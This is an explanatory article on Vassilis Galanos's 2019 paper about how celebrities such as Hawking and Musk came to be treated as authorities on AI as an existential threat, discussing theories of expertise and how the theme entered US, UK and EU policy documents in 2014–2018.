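# Vassilis Galanos's 2019 paper on prestigious commentators and AI as an existential threat

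## What does the paper argue, and where did it come from?

*Exploring expanding expertise* (2019), by Vassilis Galanos, is a twelve-page journal article about who gets to speak with authority on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). Its subtitle is "artificial intelligence as an existential threat and the role of prestigious commentators, 2014–2018". Galanos argues that famous people from outside the field, including the cosmologist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, came to be treated as authorities on AI. In Galanos's account, their warnings influenced government policy in the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, while the people who build AI systems took little part in the debate.

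Galanos works in science and technology studies (STS), the social study of how people make, judge and use science and technology. An STS scholar can examine who issues warnings about AI, why other people find those speakers credible, and how governments and research funders respond, without having to settle whether the warnings are correct.

### The setting

An existential threat, or existential risk, is a danger that could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Such ruin includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose any say over what happens to them. Mass unemployment from automation, however grave, would not normally qualify, because societies can recover from it. The usual AI scenario is a machine that becomes more intelligent than humans and that its makers can no longer control. Writers on the subject often call the point when machines overtake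 people in intelligence "the singularity".

AI had gone through bursts of enthusiasm before. Galanos's doctoral thesis, *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which develops the article's themes, describes two slumps that AI researchers call "AI winters". These came in the mid-1970s and early 1990s, when investors lost trust in a field that had promised too much. Interest returned after 2010. The web and mobile phones had produced huge amounts of data, computers had become fast enough to process it, and neural networks, an older kind of program that learns patterns from examples, began to produce good results. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained one on ImageNet, a large database of labelled pictures. Its success at recognising images set off a new round of promises.

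The learning method behind that result dated from 1986, and the 2009 papers that introduced ImageNet never mentioned AI. Galanos stresses both points, and argues that what commentators called a breakthrough was a series of small improvements to techniques that researchers had been refining for decades, often under other names. If that is right, the label "AI" returned to public life faster than the technology changed, and a long tradition of science fiction returned with it.

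The public warnings began in 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a bestseller about machines that surpass human intelligence. Hawking and Musk both spoke out that year, with support from the Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates and the physicist Max Tegmark. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale risks, released an open letter calling for research into AI that would be "robust and beneficial". ITPro's report, *Stephen Hawking signs open letter against AI "pitfalls"*, named Hawking in the headline and Musk in the line beneath it, and described the other signatories as "dozens of scientists, professors and experts". Those dozens included AI researchers, but a reader could easily have missed them behind the two famous names. This episode complicates any simple claim that specialists were missing, though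 it fits Galanos's interest in whom the press chooses to hear.

### The argument

The outline below is based on the article's abstract and reference list, and on Galanos's later restatements, mainly the doctoral thesis and a 2024 lecture. The thesis is by far the most detailed of these, but Galanos finished it some years after the article, and in places it states the claims more strongly.

The argument starts from a gap between the commentators' reputations and what they know about AI. Galanos grants that their expertise in their own fields is "undeniable" but calls their knowledge of AI "questionable". In the lecture *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, Galanos more bluntly describes Hawking and Musk as popularising doomsday scenarios with "little to no AI programming knowledge". Programming knowledge is a demanding test for opinions about humanity's long-run future, and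 readers who think philosophers or economists can contribute to that subject may want a different test.

Journalists then spread the warnings. When a remark by one celebrated figure became news, others responded to it in the same newspapers and websites. Galanos calls these figures "expanding experts", meaning people who use prestige earned in one field to speak as authorities in another. The article sets out their statements chronologically, from 2014 to 2018, to show the exchanges between them.

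The theme spread from the press to government. In October 2016, official bodies in the UK, the EU and the US each issued a document on AI or robotics, and the discussion included scenarios in which AI escapes human control. Galanos compared the three documents, found that their drafters had consulted very few AI specialists, and saw the influence of prestigious commentators with little or no expertise in the subject.

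To Galanos, an AI specialist is someone who does the technical work of writing code, calibrating software, and getting algorithms and robots to function together. Galanos finds these specialists' voices lacking in both the press and policy, though the abstract's phrase "overall absence" leaves room for exceptions.

Some of these claims are easier to establish than others. Anyone can check what Hawking said, which newspapers printed it, and which witnesses a parliamentary committee heard. It is harder to establish that the warnings influenced policy. A committee might take up runaway AI because Hawking had warned about it, because its staff had read Bostrom, or because AI was in the news every week. Even if a chronology shows that the warnings came first, it cannot by itself show that the policy would have been different without them.

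Galanos's descriptions of how the commentators' statements affected policy vary in strength. In the abstract, Galanos sets out to trace the "impact" of the statements on policy documents. In the lecture, Galanos describes the commentators as "influencing AI policy discourse", which could mean little more than supplying its vocabulary. In one passage of the thesis, Galanos cites the article for the view that public statements about AI's existential threat "triggered" a regulatory environment. Showing that the statements caused governments to regulate would take much more evidence than showing that they supplied a vocabulary.

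In 1950, Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), issued a warning about intelligent machines that was strikingly similar to those of 2014. The difference, Galanos observes in the thesis, is that Wiener and his contemporaries were worried about their own creations, while the commentators of the 2010s were scientists judging a field outside their own.

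Who comments on AI also matters in practice, because outsiders' verdicts have affected research before. In the early 1970s James Lighthill, an applied mathematician, wrote a critical report on the field that preceded the first AI winter, and Galanos holds that assessment by non-specialists was part of the cause. In the thesis Galanos regards celebrities' informal judgements after 2010 as a continuation of that pattern, and as persistently harmful to AI researchers. A sceptic could answer that outside scrutiny is sometimes deserved, since by Galanos's own account AI researchers in the earlier periods had exaggerated what they could deliver.

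The argument is about how an idea gained official standing, and it doesn't bear directly on whether AI could destroy humanity. A cosmologist can still be right about AI, whether through good judgement or luck, and specialists can misjudge the consequences of work they understand in every detail. Someone who believes the danger is real could therefore accept the whole argument and conclude only that the warning came from the wrong people.

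### The two recommendations

Galanos recommends that governments include AI experts in relevant policymaking and that researchers gather evidence about the networks and institutions behind the warnings.

The thesis clarifies the reasoning behind the first. Galanos writes that policymakers and journalists tend to picture AI as a particular kind of object that people either can or cannot control. Specialists are more likely to mean an approach or a general area of computing, and they adjust their terms to suit their specialism and agenda. The two groups can therefore misunderstand each other even when they use the same word. Involving specialists early would at least expose the misunderstanding.

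Specialists might not accept such an invitation, however. For the thesis, Galanos interviewed 25 UK-based AI specialists, most of them academics, between 2017 and 2019. They acknowledged that specialists had little part in making the policies that governed their work, but they showed little wish for a larger one. Many also admitted to overstating their promises when they applied for funding. Inviting specialists is therefore only a partial remedy, because some will decline and those who accept will bring their own interests, including an interest in continued funding.

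In his second, broader recommendation, Galanos asks for research on the ties between the prestigious commentators, the purposes and origins of the new institutes for the study of the future and of risk, and the long-run effect of both on AI research and development. The thesis suggests that he was prompted by seeing the same few people across several organisations that had taken up the same subject. Bostrom founded and directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and Galanos also found him listed as an adviser to the Future of Life Institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and as a member of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Hawking gave a public warning about AI at the Leverhulme Centre's opening ceremony.

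Overlapping membership like this is common in small academic fields, where the few people who work on a topic sit on one another's boards. It does not show that anyone coordinated the warnings, or that the institutes changed what AI laboratories did. Galanos seems to acknowledge this by calling for empirical work. Galanos's doctoral research followed up the other recommendation first, turning to the specialists whose voices had been missing and leaving a full study of the commentators' networks for later.

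### From master's thesis to article

Galanos came to the subject from library and information science. On the staff page *Dr Vassilis Galanos*, Galanos reports taking a first degree in librarianship in Thessaloniki, completing a master's in information science at Copenhagen in 2014, and then moving to the University of Edinburgh for a research master's in 2016–17 and a doctorate in science, technology and innovation studies. Galanos is now Lecturer in Digital Work at the University of Stirling's business school and still lectures on the same themes, including in a September 2026 talk in Oslo with "expanding expertise" in its title.

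The article grew out of the Edinburgh master's thesis, *Negative Portrayals of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Online Press*, whose subtitle described a critical approach to "the singularity argument". Judging by the titles, the main focus shifted from criticising a way of portraying machines, and the argument behind it, to the people who make that argument and the governments that listen to them.

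Galanos submitted the manuscript on 22 February 2017, partway through the master's year, to *Technology Analysis & Strategic Management*, a journal on the management of technology. (Galanos became one of its associate editors in 2023, after the article came out.) The journal accepted the paper nearly eighteen months after submission. On 18 May 2018, while it was still under consideration, Galanos gave a talk at a doctoral forum at the University of Sussex on "extreme expectations and expanding expertise" in British, American and European policy documents on AI. In the subtitle, Galanos described the talk as a preliminary taxonomy and an invitation for empirical work. According to the staff page, an expanded version was to appear in the journal.

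The journal accepted the article on 10 August 2018 and published it online on 6 September. Galanos presented it under its full title at the Science in Public conference in Cardiff that December. It appeared in print on 3 April 2019 (volume 31, issue 4, pages 421 to 432), so it is dated 2019 although its evidence stops in 2018.

Galanos must have added some material after submitting the paper in February 2017, because the reference list includes the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence's report of April 2018 and the period given in the title ends in 2018. It is unclear how much else changed. The master's thesis dealt with the press and the Sussex talk with policy documents, so the policy half of the article may have grown considerably during revision. The first submission could already have included some of it, since the three official documents of October 2016 had come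 out four months earlier.

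## What is an "expanding expert", and who counts as an expert on AI risk?

Galanos built the idea of the expanding expert on studies of expertise and experience, a branch of science and technology studies that asks who counts as an expert and why. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans started this branch in 2002. They treated expertise as something a person has or lacks, regardless of the titles other people give them.

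### Expertise as membership of a community

In Collins and Evans's theory, people become experts by joining a community that already has the skill. Through long contact with its members, they absorb ways of working and talking that nobody can fully write down. Galanos quotes Collins and colleagues' later description of expertise as "socialisation into an expert domain".

On this view, formal qualifications matter less than most people assume. Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, use "core-set" for the scientists, often only a dozen, whose experiments or theories bear directly on a controversy. The physicists who argue over the detection of gravitational waves hold the same degrees as thousands of others and differ from them only in their experience of the problem.

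By the same reasoning, people without degrees can be experts. After fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl accident contaminated the hills of Cumbria in north-west England, the sociologist Brian Wynne studied how government scientists dealt with local sheep farmers. The farmers knew how their sheep behaved and where rainwater ran, and had long farmed near the Sellafield nuclear plant, but the scientists were reluctant to take their advice. Collins and Evans object to calling such people "lay experts" because they consider the farmers experts who simply lacked certification.

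The farmers had what Collins and Evans call contributory expertise, enough skill to add to the work of a field. Interactional expertise is the ability to discuss that work competently with the people who do it, without being able to do it oneself. A sociologist who spends years among physicists may acquire it. Dandurand, Claveau and colleagues (2020) stress in *Social Dynamics of Expectations and Expertise* that even this takes some immersion, including direct dealings with practitioners, so following a subject in the newspapers would not be enough.

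Collins and Evans wanted these distinctions because they thought their own discipline, STS, no longer had a way to decide who should take part in technical decisions. STS scholars had shown that certified scientists are not the only people with relevant knowledge, and had concluded that more people should take part. Collins and Evans agreed, but asked how far participation should extend, which they called the Problem of Extension.

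They answered by separating two grounds for taking part. Experience gives people a right to contribute to the technical side of a decision, and a stake in the outcome gives them a political right to be heard. They imagine London financiers buying the Cumbrian farms just before the accident and keeping the farmers on as managers. The owners' stake would have passed to the financiers, but the farmers would still have had their knowledge of sheep and rainwater.

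### What Galanos adds

According to Galanos, this body of work has dealt mostly with vertical relations, between scientists at the top and lay citizens below. The expanding expert moves horizontally, from one field to another. In the thesis, Galanos calls people who make this move "core scientists".

Collins and Evans had already noted that in the 1950s and 1960s a good scientific training seemed to entitle a person to speak with authority in other fields too, which they thought a damaging mistake. They wrote that scientists have "nothing special to offer" to technical decisions in public life outside their specialisms. They use the phrase "distance lends enchantment" to describe how scientists tend to become certain about distant fields sooner than the core-set, whose members face one another's objections every day. Scientists learn about those fields from journals, colleagues and the media,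 all of which simplify.

On that account, Hawking had the same standing on AI as any other member of the public. Galanos adds the question of how such a person becomes an authority anyway, and answers it mainly by pointing to prestige.

### How prestige crosses from one field to another

Evolutionary theory offers one possible mechanism. In *The evolution of prestige*, which is in the article's reference list, Henrich and Gil-White (2001) define prestige by the deference people give freely, rather than the submission a bully forces from them. They argue that humans benefit from copying successful people, and so evolved a tendency to seek them out and flatter them in return for closeness and a chance to learn. A newcomer who cannot judge skill directly can save a lot of effort by watching whom everyone else defers to, but may never find out what the deference was originally for.

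The theory can explain Hawking's authority on AI only if the deference he earned in cosmology carries over to computing. There is some evidence that it does. In *The Big Man Mechanism* (2015), Joseph Henrich and colleagues cite research on university sports teams in which players sought advice on many topics from prestigious teammates. But there was little experimental support when Galanos wrote. In *Trusting the experts* (2021), Brand, Mesoudi and Morgan noted that earlier studies had confirmed that people prefer to learn from the prestigious, but that no experiment had explicitly addressed whether this preference stays within the field where the prestige arose.

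*The emergence and adaptive use of prestige in an online social learning task* (2020) describes an experiment in which volunteers answered quiz questions and could copy another player. It measured a player's prestige by how often others had copied them. The hypothesis was that following the most-copied player would help only if the earlier copiers had been able to see who was answering correctly. By this reasoning, the shortcut should fail for forecasts of human extinction, which have no such scores. An editor who prints a famous person's warning because other editors have done so learns nothing about whether that person is good at forecasting AI.

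The anthropologist Hélène Mialet spent ten years studying the people and machines that kept Hawking in public view. She observed and interviewed him and those around him, including nurses, students, engineers and journalists. A personal assistant handled the media and public requests. A graduate assistant looked after the machines and prepared images for talks, students worked through equations and extended Hawking's ideas, and a synthesiser supplied his voice. Mialet argues that the more helpers and equipment a powerful person has, the more that person seems to stand alone. She does not conclude that Hawking was a fraud. She thinks the same is true of presidents and chief executives, and that Hawking's disability only made the arrangement easier to see.

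Galanos concludes from this that other people helped make Hawking's expertise credible, and with it the futures he warned about. For example, one of the 2014 warnings was an article in *The Independent* that Hawking wrote with Tegmark, the physicist Frank Wilczek and Stuart Russell, an AI researcher and co-author of a standard textbook on the subject. Hawking was the first author, and the headline named only him. His fame may have attracted readers, but the expanding expert was partly presenting a specialist's view, which we would miss if we looked only at the most famous name.

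### Five commentators

Hawking fits the thesis's definition best. He was a core scientist in the study of black holes and the early universe but had no comparable record in AI. He also expanded into subjects well beyond AI. CASTAC's *Stephen Hawking, Automation, and Politics* (2017), an essay on an anthropology blog, calls him "an Oracle" and lists his concerns at the time, including inequality, Brexit, overpopulation and epidemic disease.

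Tegmark also began as a physicist and cosmologist, but by the end of the period he had published a book on AI, *Life 3.0*, and become president of the Future of Life Institute. Someone who does such work for long enough, in regular contact with AI researchers, may acquire interactional expertise. The term "expanding expert" would then describe his original field but give little indication of what he now knows about AI.

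Musk and Gates are not core scientists in any field, so they fit only the looser definition in the article's abstract, where Galanos applies the term to a group of "intellectuals, scientists, and entrepreneurs". The looser definition is more useful because entrepreneurs were among the most widely heard commentators, but it groups together people with very different grounds for being heard. Gates, who wrote software before he ran a software company, may have what Collins and Evans call "referred expertise". This category covers people who manage technical work they could not do themselves but who have done related work and know what it involves. Collins and Evans warn against stretching the idea to distant fields, and it is debatable how close 1970s programming is to machine learning. Musk had invested in AI companies, by his own account to keep an eye on the technology, and later helped to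 fund the laboratory OpenAI, but investors vary widely in how much they learn from talking to engineers.

Galanos remarks that the commentators lack programming knowledge, but this doesn't show whether they had interactional expertise, because programming is a test of contributory expertise. To find out whether Musk or Tegmark had interactional expertise, a researcher would need to know whom they talked to, for how long, and whether AI specialists found their conversation competent.

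Bostrom is the hardest of the five to classify. His public reputation rests largely on his work on existential risk and machine intelligence, which is also what journalists quote him on, so his prestige doesn't come from another field. Anyone who denies that he is an expert has to argue that his field does not produce knowledge, or that its knowledge is irrelevant to policy.

Collins and Evans's theory is of little help with that dispute. They say people first judge which fields are relevant to a decision, and then who is expert within those fields. Astronomy might qualify as relevant, for example, but not astrology. Their theory is about the second judgement, and they admit to having "almost nothing to say" about the first. Rip (2003), in *Constructing Expertise*, criticised their decision to start from core-sets at all. That starting point can be awkward, as it is for AI risk, where machine-learning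 researchers and philosophers of risk could each claim to be the core-set and no earlier controversy has settled which of them is right.

### Does building AI qualify someone to judge its dangers?

The main objection to Galanos's argument is that making AI systems and judging their long-run consequences may require different knowledge. Dandurand and colleagues, writing in the same tradition as Galanos, make a similar point. They write that understanding a technology in detail does not guarantee accurate expectations about how it will change society, partly because technical specialists usually lack expertise in the places where people will use it. They also note that specialists have a motive to talk up their own technology. Their evidence comes from 18 months of fieldwork on one mapping project at a humanitarian organisation, where programmers and aid workers each knew things the others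 did not.

Extending that finding to human extinction is a large step. Aid workers have handled real emergencies, and their experience can correct a programmer's assumptions. Nobody has experience of an AI catastrophe on the scale of extinction, so if expertise comes from experience, there may be no expert on the question as a whole. People can still be expert on parts of it, such as how learning systems fail, how states behave in an arms race, or how earlier regulators coped with dangerous technologies. Many of the disagreements concern these parts. Marginal Revolution's *Who are the real AI experts?* (2023), a post on an economics blog, traces the dispute to differing assumptions about whether future AIs would coordinate with one another, how much competition with China matters, and what regulation can achieve. Programmers have no special training in the last two.

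Credentials don't settle whether a claim is true, either. Collins and Evans illustrate this with cold fusion, the supposed production of nuclear energy at room temperature. Martin Fleischmann, one of its originators, had excellent qualifications and more direct experience of the experiments than almost anyone, and he kept believing in it after most scientists had rejected it. Members of the public who dismissed cold fusion were relying on a social judgement that the scientific community had settled the question. They could not make the same judgement about AI risk in 2014–2018, because the specialists who did speak in public disagreed with each other. Russell supported Hawking's statements, while the roboticist Rodney Brooks dismissed Musk's call for regulation as nonsensical.

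Much of this does not undermine Galanos's case for hearing specialists, because it does not depend on their predicting the future correctly. In the thesis, Galanos argues that without the people who do the everyday work, the public cannot check grand promises and fears against what the systems can do. Specialists' uncertainties are also useful, because they can expose overconfidence in people who have an interest in a technology but little experience of developing it.

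Galanos draws support from Donald MacKenzie's *The Certainty Trough* (1998). MacKenzie, a sociologist who had studied nuclear missile guidance systems, drew a curve showing how people's uncertainty about a technology varies with their distance from the production of knowledge about it. Those who produce the knowledge are quite uncertain, because they know how the tests can mislead. Uncertainty is lowest among people who are committed to the technology but only use the results, and this dip is the trough. Uncertainty rises again among people who are alienated from the institutions involved or who favour a rival technology.

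Galanos adds that the curve should not be taken at face value, since some AI practitioners do routine work and produce little new knowledge. The curve also doesn't fit all the commentators. Musk and Gates, who had money and reputations in technology, could plausibly belong in the trough. Hawking had no such commitment to AI, so if he was overconfident, "distance lends enchantment" explains it better. MacKenzie's curve also concerns confidence that a technology performs as its backers say, whereas the commentators warned that machines might perform far too well.

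Uncertainty among specialists would not show that the warnings were exaggerated, either. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Huw Price (2023), a philosopher who co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, sets out a rule familiar from aviation safety: the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He complains that well-qualified commentators on AI neglect this rule. By his reasoning, a specialist who says that nobody knows whether AI will escape human control has given a reason for precaution. But the rule sets no threshold for how improbable a failure must be, and specialists' knowledge of actual systems is one of the few things that could help narrow estimates of the risk.

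Galanos concedes in the thesis that there is "no way to tell" who should have the right to question AI, for example when advising on policy. Galanos's reason is that the field's founders set out to understand intelligence in general, which gave psychologists, philosophers and many others a legitimate interest. In the 1990s some AI researchers still presented their field as all-encompassing, but they called for firmer boundaries once the hype had attracted futurists, journalists and politicians. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni asked the former US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger whether he would like "to hear my thoughts about the Vietnam War" after Kissinger published an essay on the dangers of AI in 2018.

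The concession is less damaging than it sounds because Collins and Evans separate two grounds for taking part, political rights and expertise. Everyone has a stake in human survival, so Hawking, Kissinger and any other citizen had a political right to say how much risk is acceptable. That right gave their opinions no extra weight on how AI systems work or what those systems could soon do. A parliamentary committee would have had good reason to call Russell and Brooks on those questions and ask them why they disagreed.

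## What did the paper find in the press and in government documents?

Galanos's evidence is a chronology of public statements, set beside official documents from the same years. Galanos later used the same method in the thesis, citing a historian's remark that a chronology "shapes the historical argument" and MacKenzie's point that people who study social processes can seldom run experiments and must wait for events that serve the same purpose. These are good reasons to work with dates, but the results depend on which events the compiler includes.

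Neither the abstract nor the thesis's description of the method gives a rule for choosing which statements to include. This matters because a list built around famous people's remarks will tend to show them making most of the statements. The article draws on statements by Hawking, Musk, Gates and Tegmark, and quotes directly from one of Musk's interviews. The rest of the sequence comes from news reports and other papers.

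### The warnings in order

The first warning was the article by Hawking, Tegmark, Wilczek and Russell. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) dates it to April 2014 in a table of such warnings. The four writers used *Transcendence*, a film about a scientist whose mind is uploaded to a computer, as their starting point.

Musk followed in June, when presenters on the American business channel CNBC asked him about his investments in two AI companies, DeepMind and Vicarious. According to a transcript in *Elon Musk interested in AI safety*, a thread on the web forum LessWrong, he replied that he was not looking for a return and thought there was "potentially a dangerous outcome". Galanos quotes this interview in the article, but in the thesis he reads it less charitably, as Musk preparing an excuse to invest. Musk also mentioned the *Terminator* films, as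 Fortune (2017) later recalled. Although many people on the forum already took the danger seriously, one commenter on the thread wrote that anyone who brings up Skynet, the murderous computer in those films, is probably not worth listening to.

Both statements came before Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which appeared that July. In the thesis, Galanos describes the warnings as following the book, and *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses* (2017) gives the same order. That order is right for the autumn and winter statements but not for the first two, so the book cannot have prompted the whole series. Bostrom could still have influenced Hawking and Musk, because he had been publishing on the subject for years.

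In October Musk spoke at an event held by the aeronautics and astronautics department of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where he was a guest because he builds rockets. He guessed that AI was "our biggest existential threat" and compared developing it to summoning a demon. Fortune used the comparison in its headline, *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’* (2014).

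Hawking's best-known warning came on 2 December, in an interview about the new communication system Intel had built for him, which used predictive text. *The Guardian* ran the story under the headline "Artificial intelligence could spell end of human race". More than ten years later, *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on international law, still cites that report in arguing that states must regulate AI.

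Galanos dates Gates's support for Hawking and Musk to 2014, but the remark people usually quote is from January 2015, the month of the Future of Life Institute's open letter. Gates wrote that he was "in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence". He expected machines to take over many jobs first, which he thought would be good if people managed it well, and the danger to follow a few decades later. He added that he agreed with Musk "and some others" and could not understand why some people were not concerned.

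The mistake over the date is small, and Gates's remark is among the best support for Galanos's claim that the commentators' statements reinforced one another. Gates endorsed Musk by name but offered no technical argument. A reader who trusted Gates on computers now had a reason to trust Musk on AI, although neither man had added evidence about what AI systems could do.

Also in January 2015, Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* notes a suspicion that the gift was meant to prevent public hostility to a profitable technology. That motive is hard to prove, but the gift shows that a rich commentator can fund a field of research as well as publicise it, which a study of press statements alone would miss.

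In October 2016, Hawking spoke at the opening of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. Galanos describes the speech as a warning about AI's catastrophic future, but Hawking said that powerful AI would be "either the best, or the worst thing, ever to happen to humanity". In *29 scientists* (2018), a blog post on experts and authority, an anthropologist attributes the appeal of Musk and similar figures to charisma in the sociologist Max Weber's sense, which is authority based on followers' belief in a person's exceptional gifts. The anthropologist admits to having been called an "AI expert" too, despite never claiming to build AI.

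### The American and British reports

The White House and the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee both published reports on AI on 12 October 2016. Hawking's Cambridge speech came a week later, so it cannot have influenced either report, though his earlier statements could have. Galanos writes in the thesis that proposals for regulating AI and robotics that year often cited Hawking.

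Officials may cite Hawking because he persuaded them, because readers will expect to see him, or because they want to explain why they are not acting on his fears. The American report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, discussed superintelligent machines, but its drafters concluded that such long-term worries should have little effect on current policy. They gave much more space to issues such as jobs, fairness, and the safety of self-driving cars and drones.

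The Commons committee thought it was too soon to regulate the whole field, but it wanted scrutiny of the ethical, legal and social questions to begin at once, and recommended a standing commission on AI to do this. Such a commission could have considered human extinction, but the committee had many other reasons to recommend one.

Corinne Cath and colleagues compared the American, British and European reports in *Artificial Intelligence and the 'Good Society'* (2018), which is in Galanos's reference list. They judged that the reports dealt adequately with a range of ethical, social and economic topics but lacked an overall political vision and a long-term strategy. The lack of a long-term strategy would be surprising if fear of runaway machines had been driving policy, because that fear is about the long term. Galanos could still be right that the theme had entered official documents, even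 if it wasn't prominent there. But the comparison suggests that someone reading the reports for another purpose would not have thought existential risk was their main subject.

### One clause in the European Parliament

Of the three documents, the European one best supports Galanos's argument, and enough of its drafting history is public to trace a single clause from start to finish.

In 2015 the European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee set up a working group to draw up civil law rules for robots. According to the Parliament's *European civil law rules in robotics*, the group's purpose was to respond to legal and ethical issues raised by new developments in robotics and AI. It delivered a draft on 31 May 2016. In one of the recitals, the opening clauses that give reasons for a measure, the drafters wrote that AI could overtake human intelligence "within the space of a few decades". If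 people failed to prepare, this could challenge "humanity's capacity to control its own creation", and perhaps also its capacity to ensure "the survival of the species".

That passage describes an existential threat in the full sense, and it appeared in an official text some eighteen months after Hawking's December interview. Members of the Parliament then began to weaken the wording. Parltrack's *Activities of Mady DELVAUX related to 2015/2103(INL)*, which records the work of the Luxembourg member in charge of the report, lists an amendment replacing "within the space of a few decades" with "in a long-term perspective". Another amendment, which Parltrack dates to October 2016, would have moved the danger to "some future point".

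The European Parliament adopted the resolution, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), by a large majority on 16 February 2017. The recital in the final text mentions only the possibility that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term, and omits the draft's words about control and the survival of the species.

The practical recommendations instead concerned liability, professional conduct and regulation. In its own summary, the Parliament presents robotics as the start of a new industrial revolution that raises legal and ethical issues, and asks the European Commission to propose a law on liability. EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence* (2017) describes a voluntary code of conduct for researchers and designers, and a possible European agency to give public authorities "technical, ethical and regulatory expertise". Such an agency is close to what Galanos recommends.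 The resolution was only a request, which the Commission could refuse if it gave reasons.

### Why the order of events is weak evidence of influence

Galanos makes three claims about policy that need different kinds of proof. One is that the theme of existential threat appears in official documents. The text of the draft recital proves this for the European Parliament.

Another possibility is that officials relied on a prestigious commentator. A footnote, a quotation, or an interview in which a drafter recalled reading Hawking would be good evidence of this. The recital names nobody. Galanos says many documents did name Hawking, and in those a reader can see that his words reached the drafters and judge how they used them.

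The last claim is that the commentators changed policy. A chronology can rule this out in particular cases, but it cannot prove it. The Cambridge speech, for example, could not have influenced the reports published the week before it. The European working group began in 2015, after the first warnings, so the warnings may have prompted it, but the committee could also have been reacting to self-driving cars.

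There were many other possible causes, some of them technical. In March 2016, two months before the working group delivered its draft, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game that many people had thought too dependent on context for a machine to master. Galanos counts the match among the events that inflated expectations of AI.

Fear for jobs may better explain the push to regulate AI. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne circulated a study estimating how susceptible about 700 occupations were to computerisation. Galanos writes in the thesis that its alarming tables were used as evidence for regulating AI. GantNews began its report on the European draft with the idea that robots which take people's jobs should pay taxes, and only then quoted the line about the survival of the species. Companies also had an interest in how AI was regulated. Google,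 Facebook, Microsoft, IBM, DeepMind and Amazon founded the Partnership on AI in 2016, and in the thesis Galanos cites critics who believe that firms took up AI ethics partly to avoid regulation.

Even the idea of a creation escaping its maker could have come from literature rather than from Hawking. The European resolution opens by mentioning Frankenstein's monster, Pygmalion, the golem of Prague and Karel Čapek's robots. Mady Delvaux, the member in charge of it, had studied Latin, Greek and French literature and worked as a teacher before entering politics. "I am not a scientist," she told Weng in an interview in *A European perspective on robot law*. She may have read about Hawking's warnings in the newspapers, but she would have known the older stories long before.

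This evidence does not rule out that the commentators had influence. They may have made it respectable for a parliamentary committee to mention human extinction, even though members later removed the clause. To find out, a researcher could interview Delvaux and her staff, or search the working group's papers for the clause's first appearance and for what its author had been reading. The researcher could also ask why members removed it. If they did so because AI specialists objected, specialists had more influence on the final text than Galanos allows.

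Officials in Washington, London and Brussels all had access to the same widely reported warnings but responded differently. The Americans considered the danger and set it aside, while the Europeans wrote it into a draft and then cut most of it. So the warnings were not enough by themselves to produce a policy. Any effect they had depended on who was drafting and what else those people were worried about.

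Policy documents are also poor evidence of how the public took the warnings. In *Expectations of artificial intelligence and the performativity of ethics*, Kerr, Barry and Kelleher first analysed public documents to see who was shaping expectations of AI, much as Galanos did, and then surveyed members of the public. A chronology of press statements has no equivalent to that survey, so it can't show whether people believed the statements by Hawking and Musk that newspapers printed.

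### Were the specialists absent?

The claim that AI specialists were absent is false if taken literally. Russell co-wrote the article that opened the series and signed the open letter of January 2015. *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses* names two more AI researchers who took part in the debate. Tom Dietterich argued against fully autonomous systems at a technology forum held by an American military research agency in 2015, and Vincent Conitzer wrote in 2016 about why many practitioners do not worry about the singularity. Fortune (2015) reported that by July 2015, 37 research groups had received shares of $7 million from the programme that Musk was helping to fund. Much of the funded work was about nearer problems, such as the legal consequences of machines acting independently.

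Governments heard from specialists too. While preparing its report, the White House held a public workshop on the safety and control of AI with Carnegie Mellon University, one of the oldest centres of AI research. The Lords committee that reported in April 2018 took evidence from Aaron Sloman, who had worked in AI since the 1970s. In the thesis, Galanos cites Sloman's view that a British computing programme of the 1980s nearly failed partly because it bought unsuitable machines in bulk "just because it is British".

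Galanos knows about some of these exceptions. In the thesis, Galanos discusses Russell at length, along with Brooks and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind the recent progress, and describes those who answered Musk and the other famous figures as "a few, yet influential". The claim is better understood as one about proportion, that specialists spoke far less often or less audibly than people with bigger names. That is plausible, and the coverage of the open letter supports it. But a chronology of notable statements can't establish the proportion. That would require taking a fixed set of newspapers and official reports, listing everyone quoted or consulted in them, and working out what share did technical work on AI.

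It would also help to separate the press from government, because the press provides better evidence for Galanos's argument. A specialist could speak there and still not reach the public. In 2015, for instance, LeCun warned about hype in an interview with *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineering magazine. He complained that people who say neural networks work "just like the brain" give them an aura of magic, and that such claims had brought on AI winters before. Galanos remarks that the interview was read mostly within the AI community, so few readers of the stories about Hawking would have come across it.

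When Kissinger's essay appeared in 2018, LeCun gave his own explanation for the imbalance. He wrote that serious scientists avoid speculating about the distant future to protect their credibility, and he saw nothing wrong with that. He thought non-scientists accustomed to power were filling the gap because they were afraid of losing control. This second claim is more a jibe than an argument, but the first is a problem for Galanos's account because it means that some specialists were missing by choice, and journalists could hardly quote forecasts that specialists had declined to make.

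The thesis cites Gong, who analysed the response to Kissinger's essay and found that Nicola Sturgeon, then First Minister of Scotland, had shared it online and that Jim Mattis, the US Defense Secretary, had also taken note of it. The AI researchers' replies circulated mainly among themselves. This comes closer than any of the 2016 documents to showing that a famous outsider got politicians' attention while specialists failed to, though neither politician is known to have changed a policy because of the essay.

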